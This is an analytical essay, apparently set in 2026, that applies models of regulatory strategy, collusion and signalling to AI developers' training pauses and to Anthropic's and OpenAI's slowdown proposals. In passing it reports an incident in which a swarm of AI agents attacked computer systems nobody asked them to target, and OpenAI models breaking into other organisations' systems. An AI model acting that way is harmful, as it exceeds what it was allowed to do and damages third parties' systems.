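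### Where a pause fits the models

A pause most closely matches the first period of Denicolò's model, in which the efficient firm adopts the clean technology alone and loses business to its rival. A developer that pauses likewise loses business to its competitors for as long as the pause lasts. The pause itself places no burden on them, so a developer that hopes to raise its rivals' costs loses money until a government makes a rule.

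A developer can also end a pause at any time, which fits Denicolò's model of signalling but not Maxwell and colleagues' model of preemption.

A pause also differs from both models in that it may bring in money, because chips that are not training new AI models can serve customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses 19 percent of its computing power to serve customers and 64 percent to develop more capable models. After a slowdown, it uses 51 percent to serve customers and 19 percent for development. A company that had been short of chips to serve its customers could earn more during a pause than before it, until competitors' models pulled ahead.

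Firms in the Cournot model all sell the same product, and a rule helps one of them by raising the price. But AI developers compete largely on what their models can do, so a rule could help a developer by keeping its competitors' models worse than its own for longer, even if prices hardly moved.

A factory that switches to a clean technology stops polluting, but a developer that pauses usually leaves its current models in use and only postpones the risks of the next one.

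### How much a pause has to change the odds

A pause pays for itself through politics only if

monthly loss × length of the pause < change in the chance of a rule × monthly value of the rule × months the rule lasts.

If the developer wants to raise its rivals' costs, the change is an increase in the chance of a rule, and the value is the extra profit it would earn under the rule compared with having no rule and no pause. If it wants to preempt a rule, the change is a decrease in that chance, and the value is the loss it avoids.

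In a hypothetical example, a pause costs a developer 100 a month for 1.5 months, or 150 in total. A rule that the pause makes more likely would be worth 50 a month to the developer for 24 months, or 1,200 in total. To break even, the pause must raise the chance of the rule by 150/1,200, or 12.5 percentage points. If the rule's benefits lasted only 12 months, the pause would have to raise that chance by 25 points.

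| | Loss from the pause | Value of the rule | Required change in its chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 150 | 1,200 | 12.5 points |
| Freed chips earn 40 a month | 90 | 1,200 | 7.5 points |
| Lost customers cost another 25 a month for a year | 450 | 1,200 | 37.5 points |
| The pause lasts 6 months | 600 | 1,200 | 50 points |
| Rivals adapt to the rule after 6 months | 150 | 300 | 50 points |

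emLab estimated that all the lobbying for and against the Waxman-Markey climate bill reduced its chance of passing by 13 percentage points. In the original example, one developer's six-week pause would need to have about as large an effect.

Whether a pause can be profitable also depends on how likely the rule already is to pass. If the chance is only 10 percent, a developer can't reduce it by 12.5 points, so a pause to preempt the rule can't be profitable. If the chance is already above 87.5 percent, it can't rise by 12.5 points, so a pause to help the rule pass can't be profitable either.

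The monthly loss is the hardest figure for outsiders to estimate. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement of a delay as long as the one in the example. A reader replied that the company might have finished one round of training and be using its chips for the next stage, as it would have done anyway. If a pause falls between rounds of training and the developer loses only 10 a month, a change of 1.25 points is enough to justify it.

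A pause motivated by sincere concern or by collusion does not have to meet this condition. A developer that cares about the harm can count any reduction in it as a gain, and colluding developers profit from the slowdown itself.

### How far apart the developers are

How much a developer loses by pausing depends on how close its competitors are. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, beating the 169 scored by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In October, another Claude model had shared first place with Astra, three points ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

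Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an Epoch estimate that a gap of 8 of these points corresponds to about four months, or 2 points a month. At that rate, Fable 5.2's 5-point lead amounts to about two and a half months, and a six-week pause would use up about 3 of the 5 points. Progress is uneven, however. Google went from 157 with Gemini 3.8 Flash in early September to 166 with Argon in mid-October, although Flash models are Google's smaller, cheaper ones. A competitor is therefore more likely to overtake the leader during a short pause if it is about to release a model than if it has just released one.

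Open-weight developers, which let anyone download their models, are further behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. On cybersecurity alone, Mantell and Stewart put the gap at six to seven months. These are gaps between public models, and the leading companies may have better unreleased ones.

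If Kimi's developer kept up its pace while the leader made no progress for six weeks, the 93-day gap between them would shrink to about 50 days. That could cost the leader money even if Kimi never caught up. Mozilla found that the best open-weight model cost 60 percent as much as the best closed one, and Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that cheap models of nearly equal quality would be disastrous for the leading companies' profit margins.

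Estimates of China's overall lag behind American developers are longer. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the lead at 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Chinese developers train on the output of American models and use algorithms that American companies discovered, so they would have less to copy during a halt. A developer that pauses may therefore lose much less business to followers that depend on its progress than to an independent competitor just behind it.

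### Who would gain from which rule

The table shows how four kinds of American rule would likely affect five kinds of developer, assuming that the rules don't reach the foreign developer.

| | Limit on the rate of progress | Mandatory audits | Licensing | Compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Keeps its lead for longer, unless the rule sets a fixed ceiling | Small cost | Faces less entry, but goes through each new procedure first | Gains if its rivals' models are above the threshold and its own are below |
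| Close follower | Takes longer to overtake, but saves on research | Small cost | Faces less entry and learns from the leader's applications | Depends on how efficiently it trains |
| Small developer | Little effect while it is far behind | Heavy cost if the law covers it | Heavy cost and delay | Gains if it stays below the threshold |
| Open-weight developer | Gains if exempt, but has less to copy | Has to test for changes that users might make | May be unable to qualify | Gains if it trains efficiently |
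| Foreign developer | Catches up, but has less to copy | Gains slightly | Gains if it can still sell in the United States | Gains if the threshold covers its American rivals |

The form of a limit on progress matters a great deal to the leader. Suppose everyone's models improve by 2 points a month and the leader is 5 points ahead. If a law halves everyone's pace, a follower needs five months to reach the leader's present level instead of two and a half. If the law forbids anyone to go beyond that level, the lead disappears after two and a half months. If it halves the pace of American companies only, a foreign developer 12 points behind catches up with the leader in a year. A rule that was expected to benefit the leader for 24 months may then do so for only 12, and the pause in the earlier example would have to raise the chance of the rule by 25 percentage points to be worthwhile.

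One of AI Futures Project's proposed options would require companies to spend perhaps 70 percent of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25 percent on safety research that they publish. It argues that such limits apply equally to all frontier companies, but the burden could still be unequal. A company with many customers can easily fill its 70 percent, while the company in Larsen and Dean's example, which starts at 19 percent, would have to sell nearly four times as much computing power or leave chips idle. Another option would let companies use AI for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. This would most hurt the company with the best unreleased model.

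Any limit that covers all the close competitors also saves them money, because each can spend less on keeping up with the others. Schinkel and Spiegel found the same effect when firms coordinated their sustainability investments. A close follower with no realistic chance of overtaking the leader could therefore favour such a limit too.

Mandatory audits would take a much smaller share of a large developer's revenue than of a small one's. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a Massachusetts proposal that would require big AI developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. If each assessment cost $10 million, a developer would spend $30 million a year. That is 30 percent of revenue for a company that brings in $100 million, but less than 0.05 percent for Anthropic, whose annual revenue Cloutier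 and colleagues put above $65 billion in August 2026.

An audit law would add little to the costs of a developer that already pays for outside evaluators, as Anthropic does. But audits are a fixed cost, so they would give large rivals no reason to sell less. Even if Anthropic captured every dollar that three large rivals spent on audits over two years, it would gain only $180 million. Its revenue over six weeks is about $7.5 billion. If a pause cost just 1 percent of that, the pause would have to raise the chance of the law passing by 42 percentage points to break even. Raising rivals' costs is therefore an implausible reason to pause in support of an audit law, unless audits also delayed rivals' releases or kept newcomers out.

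Licensing could keep newcomers out more effectively, because a developer would need permission before training or releasing a model. As in Denicolò's entry example, established companies could profit from such a rule even if it burdened everyone equally. A milder version would let the government block only the most dangerous models. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a draft bill with thresholds of $1 billion in damage, or 50 deaths or serious injuries.

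The leader also has reasons to fear licensing. It would usually be the first to apply with a more capable model, and its approval could take longer because officials would still be learning how to assess such models. If the first approval took three months and later ones took one month, a lead of two and a half months would shrink to two weeks. Licensing would also depend on officials' judgement, and AI Futures Project warns that a government could more easily use risk assessments against a company it disliked than limits on computing power.

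Open-weight developers would probably find a licence hardest to get, since they cannot watch how people use a model or withdraw it once people have downloaded it. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and declined to impose one.

A compute threshold limits a law to developers that used more than a set number of computing operations to train a model. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape for years how California applies SB 53, its law on advanced AI. Anthropic called a threshold of 10²⁶ operations a starting point when it supported the law, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵.

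A threshold favours developers who can train a good model with fewer operations. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. If he is right, the higher threshold would be a better way for Anthropic to raise rivals' costs, since it would cover more of their models than of its own.

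Two facts could weaken this conclusion. A reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that McCandlish's statement does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models used more than 10²⁶ operations, in which case the company would have to comply under either threshold. The lower threshold would also cover more small companies, an objection the investor David Sacks made to a draft bill he attributed to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026). But a large developer gains from a burden on startups only if they would otherwise take its customers, and lawmakers could exempt startups by adding a minimum revenue to the threshold.

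### What a pause could reveal

A developer might pause to show that companies can afford to slow down. This is close to the signal in Denicolò's model, because the government doubts that companies can bear the cost and the developer knows more about that cost than the government does. The government would also see whether customers left during the pause, which the government in Denicolò's model cannot.

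A short pause would still be weak evidence for a long rule. A 24-month rule would last 16 times as long as a 1.5-month pause, but in the constructed example for Denicolò's model the signal was reliable only up to a ratio of about 1.65. At that ratio, a developer would have to pause for more than 14 months before the government could be sure that slowing cost it little. After a 1.5-month pause, the government would make the rule only about 10 percent of the time. The numbers for the AI market are different, but the gap between 1.5 and 14 months is large. A developer with plenty of money and a comfortable lead may also be able to afford a pause that its competitors could not.

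A developer might instead pause because it has seen evidence of grave danger. The pause would then signal danger to a government that is unsure about the harm, whereas the government in Denicolò's model already knows the harm. In that model, an efficient firm can send the signal at lower cost than an inefficient one. But a developer with alarming evidence loses just as many customers by pausing as one with reassuring evidence, so it has more reason to pause only if it cares about the harm or would bear part of it.

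Suppose that a pause costs the developer 150 and an accident would cost it 2,000. If the evidence is reassuring, a pause reduces the chance of an accident by 1 percentage point, which is worth 20 to the developer. If the evidence is grave, a pause reduces the chance by 10 points, which is worth 200. The developer pauses only if the evidence is grave, so the government can infer from a pause that it is. If an accident would cost the developer only 1,000, a pause would be worth at most 100, and the developer would never pause to avoid its own losses, however much other people stood to lose.

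Legal liability can therefore make a pause more informative by increasing the developer's own share of the harm. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that companies that comply with AI laws should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

The prospect of a profitable rule makes a pause less informative. If the developer also expected a political gain of 150, it would pause whether the evidence was reassuring or grave, and the government would learn nothing about the danger. Unlike Denicolò's signal, a warning about risk is therefore most convincing when it comes from a developer that would lose from any resulting rule.

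A single pause is unlikely to show convincingly both that the developer is seriously worried and that its competitors could slow down without losing much. If the developer loses little by pausing, the pause is better evidence that others could do the same, but weaker evidence that the developer is worried. The developer can partly avoid this problem by letting outsiders examine its evidence directly. If it only announces a pause and then resumes after six weeks, the government cannot tell whether the danger was small, the developer fixed it, or competition forced the developer to go on.

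### Why one firm's pause is unlikely to prevent a rule

A developer that pauses alone leaves its competitors free to create the danger that worries the public. On the figures above, the leader can delay the arrival of the most advanced models by at most about two and a half months, because the next company would then pass it. A company that is level with its competitors may not delay it at all. Fudan University reports that Anthropic, when it proposed a coordinated pause, said that one laboratory pausing alone would accomplish much less.

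The pause may even increase demand for a rule. When a leading developer stops work because of a danger, newspapers and legislators spread the news, which makes it easier for citizens to organize.

If the developer in the earlier example paused alone and reduced the chance of a rule by 3 percentage points, it would avoid an expected loss of 36 at a cost of 150. If four developers paused together and reduced the chance by 15 points, each would avoid an expected loss of 180. Each would also lose fewer customers, since the other three would have nothing better to offer. If that loss fell to 30 a month, the pause would cost each developer 45, and a reduction of 3.75 points would be enough to justify it.

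A developer could still free-ride on the others' pause. If one of the four kept working and the chance of the rule then fell by 11 points instead of 15, that developer would lose 48 in protection from the rule but save the 45 that pausing costs, and it could win customers from the three that had stopped. AI Futures Project calls voluntary arrangements very fragile for this reason, since one company leaving could send everyone back to racing.

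*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a way for restraint to spread without an agreement. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and those companies then tend to take more interest in those practices. This may work for practices that require little sacrifice, but a pause would require a much larger one, because a competitor would give up its chance of overtaking the leader.

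OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on how well their models predict text (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. This commitment would last longer than a pause with a fixed end date and could do more to satisfy people who want a law.

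An industry-wide pause would also be harder to distinguish from collusion. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage, and acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Companies that wanted to spend less on research and protect their margins could make the same argument. Outside competition would limit their gains, because customers could switch to open-weight or foreign developers if the American companies paused long enough for those developers to catch up.

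## The AI slowdown proposals of 2026 put to the tests

In June 2026, Anthropic's research institute wrote that it would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Critics then accused the company of nearly every self-interested motive discussed above. By the end of November, it had delayed a training run without waiting for other developers.

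### From the September essay to the November delay

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12 and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

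Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the essay the same day and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, responded favourably too. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google had all endorsed a potential pause by the end of the weekend.

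The Trump administration's allies were less welcoming. David Sacks had been the White House's AI and crypto czar until March and still chaired the president's council of science advisers. He told the companies to go ahead and slow down, but not to expect an antitrust waiver, which would let them agree on a pace without breaking competition law. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, quotes him as saying that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". On September 14, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press.

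Two weeks later, Trump hosted the industry's leaders at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that Trump described as "morally binding". It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

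On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the new model better against theft and to improve its alignment, or how well it acts as people intend. No incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, also reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on better models.

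In the same essay, Amodei asked Congress for a law based on five principles: risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. Under the last principle, the government could block the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities without corresponding improvements in safety, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

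The delay probably does little to postpone the danger. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 percent of its length. But the estimate does not measure whether the delay makes Anthropic's next model safer or harder to steal, which was the stated purpose, or whether the example might influence competitors or legislators.

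### What the critics allege

Forming a cartel and capturing a regulator are different behaviours, though critics have spoken of them as if they were the same offence. Sacks wrote that the companies wanted antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". He was accusing them of collusion, which requires no rule that burdens competitors.

Four consumers have taken this accusation to court. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow AI down, and base their complaint on the companies' public statements. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, so the consumers must show that the companies made one, and several executives praising the same idea in public is weak evidence of that.

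A real agreement would be legally risky even if every company signed it out of sincere concern. Felstead explains that American courts usually condemn agreements among competitors to limit output without considering the reasons for them. The features that would make a pause credible, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for leaving, would also help prove that an illegal agreement existed. Safety is not a reliable defence either, as the Supreme Court rejected it when an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

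Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, also called the proposal a cartel in his essay *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* His main precedent is the credit rating industry. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission designated three firms as recognised rating agencies, and it never published criteria for how others could qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. The agencies profited because a government rule kept competitors out, which is closer to raising rivals' costs than to an agreement to produce less.

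Gomez's company, Cohere, would probably benefit if the largest developers merely agreed to slow down, because a firm outside a cartel can win customers while the cartel's members hold back. It would lose if those developers also wrote standards that it could not easily meet. Gomez therefore has a commercial reason to oppose exclusion, but the danger may still be real.

Other critics say openly that the proposals could exclude rivals. Olson reports that Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have repeatedly argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could freeze their lead. The columnist Timothy Carney went further in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026), arguing that big business has no need to capture these regulations because it originated them. The investor Gavin Baker thought Amodei was surely sincere, but added that the proposals would be good for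 Anthropic's business in the long run.

These critics have interests too. Investors may own shares in companies that a slowdown would hurt, and Sacks is close to a president who treats American dominance in AI as part of his legacy. The chief executives of Nvidia and Microsoft have embraced open-weight models, which are cheaper and easier to customise. Many of the best are Chinese, and Olson notes that controls on AI could lead to restrictions that American businesses using these models would resent.

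David Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks commercial interests come first. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. Karpf also doubts that evaluators can police a company that lets them in voluntarily. Banks tolerate resident supervisors because the government requires them and can impose large fines. Without that legal force, he expects evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. This is an argument for a stronger law, so it would apply even if Anthropic had no strategic motive.

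In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and suggest how to organise safety talks in the meantime. Their opposition is unsurprising in an article for the *Washington Monthly*'s section on monopoly, but they do not sell a competing model.

Amodei has answered some of these charges better than others. In September he wrote only that Anthropic would keep advocating regulation even when accused of regulatory capture, which does not rebut the accusation. His November essay responds more directly to Sacks, who had objected to an approval process that would supersede product liability. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that AI laws should neither replace nor weaken existing liability, and that liability alone cannot ensure safety. The delay also partly answers the cartel charge, because Anthropic slowed down before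 anyone granted it a waiver. Amodei has given no comparably direct answer to the claim that his proposals would favour the leading company.

### Whether Anthropic wants to prevent a law

Amodei said Anthropic's voluntary steps demonstrated its belief in the five principles, which he wants Congress to make binding. When Anthropic signed the White House accord, he told reporters that it was only "a start". A company that wanted to preempt regulation would instead present its restraint as a reason not to regulate.

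His position on federal preemption also suggests that Anthropic does not want a national law mainly to escape strict state ones. If it did, it would insist that the law override them. Amodei opposed an attempt in 2025 to block state AI laws without replacing them with a federal law. In November 2026 he wrote that a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*) and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

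Anthropic had been more willing to limit the states a few months earlier. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for "surgical" federal preemption, which would leave the states free to regulate everything except the specific safety functions covered by the federal law. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the company wanted the federal rules to be at least as strict as the state laws they replaced. Even so, a state could not have gone further on frontier safety if the federal rules later proved too weak. The change between June and November makes preemption a less likely motive, though "in most areas" still allows exceptions.

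Anthropic's opposition to weaker liability is also hard to reconcile with the preemption explanation, because a company that offers restraint to avoid stricter regulation would probably ask for protection from lawsuits in return.

Amodei took all three positions in the same essay, so they deserve less weight than three separate pieces of evidence would. Supporting a strict federal law also commits a company to little while the president opposes one. A company's behaviour towards bills that might pass is more informative, and here Anthropic's record is mixed. In 2024 it asked California's legislators to weaken SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risks, by removing the state's power to act before any harm had occurred, which looks like softening a rule. After amendments, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it. A year later Anthropic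 endorsed SB 53, a milder bill that became law.

The record makes it unlikely that Anthropic's main aim is to avoid regulation altogether. But it does not show whether Anthropic is motivated by raising rivals' costs or by sincere concern, because a company with either motive would ask for a binding law.

### Who would pay under the rules Anthropic supports

Anthropic's June framework would have required leading developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator. Karpf's main complaint is that Anthropic already does much of this. But the costs of complying are largely fixed, so they would burden small developers that reach the frontier later, as Gomez fears, much more than OpenAI or Google.

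One provision of the framework could hurt Anthropic, and a company designing an audit law purely for its own advantage would have left it out. The framework requires evaluators to have no financial ties to the developer, and proposes a system for rating and assigning them so that companies cannot shop for a lenient one. Olson reports that sceptics point to a long list of financial and personal ties between Anthropic and METR, the nonprofit evaluator that Amodei named as an example. If a regulator found that those ties broke the rule, Anthropic would have to replace an evaluator it already works with.

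The framework would also let the government block risky models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that automates research. Like licensing, this power could delay the leading developer first, but it would give Anthropic an advantage if Anthropic could meet the safety requirements before its competitors.

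The speed limit on AI that improves AI is the hardest principle to assess. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. If Anthropic benefits from this more than its competitors do, the limit would hurt it more than them. But if a law slowed everyone in proportion, the leading company would stay ahead for longer. Amodei has published only an outline, with too little detail to tell which would happen. The text of a bill, especially any thresholds Anthropic lobbies for, will be better evidence of its motive than the principle.

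Amodei's requests concerning China fit the theory of raising rivals' costs more closely. According to Mowshowitz, he supports three bills meant to slow or restrain Chinese developers, including one on chip security. These would burden foreign competitors, cost Anthropic little, and limit how much foreign developers could gain from rules that bind only American ones. Yet Amodei's stated reason is that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first, and someone who sincerely believed this would support the same bills even without a profit motive.

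A better test of the two motives is whether Anthropic makes compliance cheaper for its competitors. Amodei says the company publishes safety techniques so that others can adopt them, and in 2025 it released Petri, a free tool for testing how models behave. This is some evidence of sincere concern, although a testing tool is not the most expensive part of compliance. Anthropic would provide stronger evidence if it gave away the misuse filters that are holding up its own releases once they worked, because its rivals could then meet a requirement that might otherwise have delayed them.

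### Lobbying, election spending and the stock offering

The most useful evidence would be what Anthropic asks for in private, but little of that is public. One exception is in antitrust law, where AI companies have approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that some senators tried to attach such an exemption to a defence bill.

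Companies that wanted to collude and companies that wanted to pause together for safety but feared a lawsuit would both ask for an antitrust exemption. The breadth of the exemption could help tell them apart. Felstead proposes a narrow mechanism with conditions that keep it from covering ordinary collusion. Companies interested only in safety should accept an exemption that applies to verified pauses and excludes prices. Refusing such limits would be much stronger evidence of collusion than asking for an exemption. Felstead also notes that the antitrust problem would mostly disappear if a law required developers to stop at specified thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

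Anthropic's election spending is consistent with its public position. In February 2026 it announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation costs more than a statement and could help elect legislators who would regulate Anthropic itself, so it is further evidence against preemption as the motive. But it cannot show why Anthropic wants regulation, because a company trying to raise its rivals' costs would support the same candidates.

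Karpf saw the planned stock offering as a sign of Anthropic's priorities, writing in September that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic listed its shares on November 19 and raised $81 billion, nearly 11 times its revenue for a six-week period. The offering shows that Anthropic wanted money and was willing to answer to shareholders who expect growth. It does not show that the company's concern is insincere, because Amodei has always argued that Anthropic has to succeed commercially to influence the industry. But it makes the delay weaker evidence that developers can afford to slow down, because a developer with $81 billion in new cash can bear a six-week delay that might ruin a poorer one.

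Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay. That rise is far too large to be explained by investors expecting a law that would burden Anthropic's competitors. If the essay had increased the chance of such a law by 10 percentage points, the law would have to be worth about 1.6 times as much as the entire company. Investors were probably responding mostly to other news or to doubts about the right price for a stock that had traded for less than two weeks. Still, the rise suggests that they did not regard the delay as a serious loss.

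The reaction of rivals' share prices would be more useful, but it is hard to observe. OpenAI is not listed, and Google's AI models are one part of a much larger business. Olson reports that global markets dipped on the Monday after the September essay, as investors considered what a slowdown would do to economic growth. That dip is better evidence of how much the economy depends on AI than of which developer would benefit.

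### Acting alone, and for how long

In June, Anthropic offered to pause only if others did. A colluding company would make that offer, but a sincere company afraid of being overtaken could make it too. Anthropic's November delay was unconditional, which counts against collusion and, more weakly, against preemption. Felstead points out that a pause each developer decides on for itself raises little antitrust concern. The companies could still be coordinating informally, with one moving first and the others following. That suspicion would grow if competitors soon announced delays of similar length without giving reasons of their own.

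The timing fits several motives. Amodei cites evidence of harm, including incidents at Anthropic, as a sincere company would. But Lotz observed that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for new restrictions were growing. A company that wants a new rule would make its case while the government is undecided, but the growing threat of restrictions is also a reason to preempt them.

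Amodei's account of what the delay sacrificed also fits more than one motive. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company trying to preempt regulation would stress its sacrifice in this way. In September, however, he had written that coordinated pacing would not require developers to give up their commercial advantage. His argument is therefore that a company loses ground if it slows down alone but can keep its advantage if its competitors slow down too. This is a good argument for a law whether he wants to reduce the danger or to keep his lead.

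Anthropic's staff changes make it less likely that the delay was just a convenient gap between training runs. The company had already moved dozens of people from its core capabilities teams in recent months, and the latest transfers included several of its most senior capabilities leads. A company that only wanted publicity could have postponed the training without moving staff. Outsiders cannot tell how much work the transfers delayed or how soon those people will return.

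The best remaining test is whether the restraint would survive without any prospect of a law, and Anthropic's past is a reason for doubt. *Time* reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped a 2023 pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were moving ahead. A strategic company would drop a restraint that was no longer likely to influence policy, but a sincere one might do the same if the restraint only handed the lead to less careful developers. The episode does show that competition can lead Anthropic to abandon its voluntary promises, as Karpf predicts.

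Mowshowitz, who agrees with Amodei on liability and state laws, also finds Anthropic's record uneven, because the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is left no choice by circumstances. January will provide only a little more evidence. Extending the pause would be informative because it would be costly, but resuming on time would be consistent with every motive, including a sincere one if the safety work had gone well.

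### OpenAI on the same tests

OpenAI's support for pacing is less conditional than Anthropic's in one respect. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support, while Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust waiver. Slowing down on its own would be evidence against collusion, but coordinating with competitors without a waiver would expose OpenAI to the legal risk that Felstead describes.

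Altman also said that OpenAI would delay its stock offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay addresses the objection Karpf made to Anthropic, but OpenAI may be giving up little. Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A company that can raise that much privately does not urgently need public shareholders. Neither this decision nor the promise on evaluators delays model training.

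OpenAI's proposed law would restrict OpenAI less than Anthropic's proposal would. Its June blueprint centres on mandatory pre-release evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on the blueprint, points out that the evaluator could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluation was not finished by a deadline. An understaffed agency would therefore have little effect. This is consistent with OpenAI trying to soften a rule it expects anyway. It could also reflect an honest fear that a slow agency would hold up useful products, in which case OpenAI should support giving the agency more staff.

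OpenAI has also opposed state laws more often. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that the federal government should regulate such risks, and in 2026 it and Google disagreed with Anthropic about the Massachusetts bill on regular outside assessments. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against strict state rules on AI. His donations are personal, so they are better evidence of disagreement among the company's leaders than of its policy.

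OpenAI has an unusually strong reason to want a milder rule, because the incident that alarmed Amodei involved OpenAI's own agents. On the day of the White House accord, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the company's models broke into other organisations' systems. Legislators responding to those events would probably have OpenAI in mind. The company's public support for pacing could be an attempt to satisfy them, or its leaders may have learned from what went wrong. OpenAI's positions on legislation make preempting or softening a rule a more plausible motive for it than for Anthropic, but they do not rule out sincere concern.

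### The voluntary schemes of 2023 and 2026

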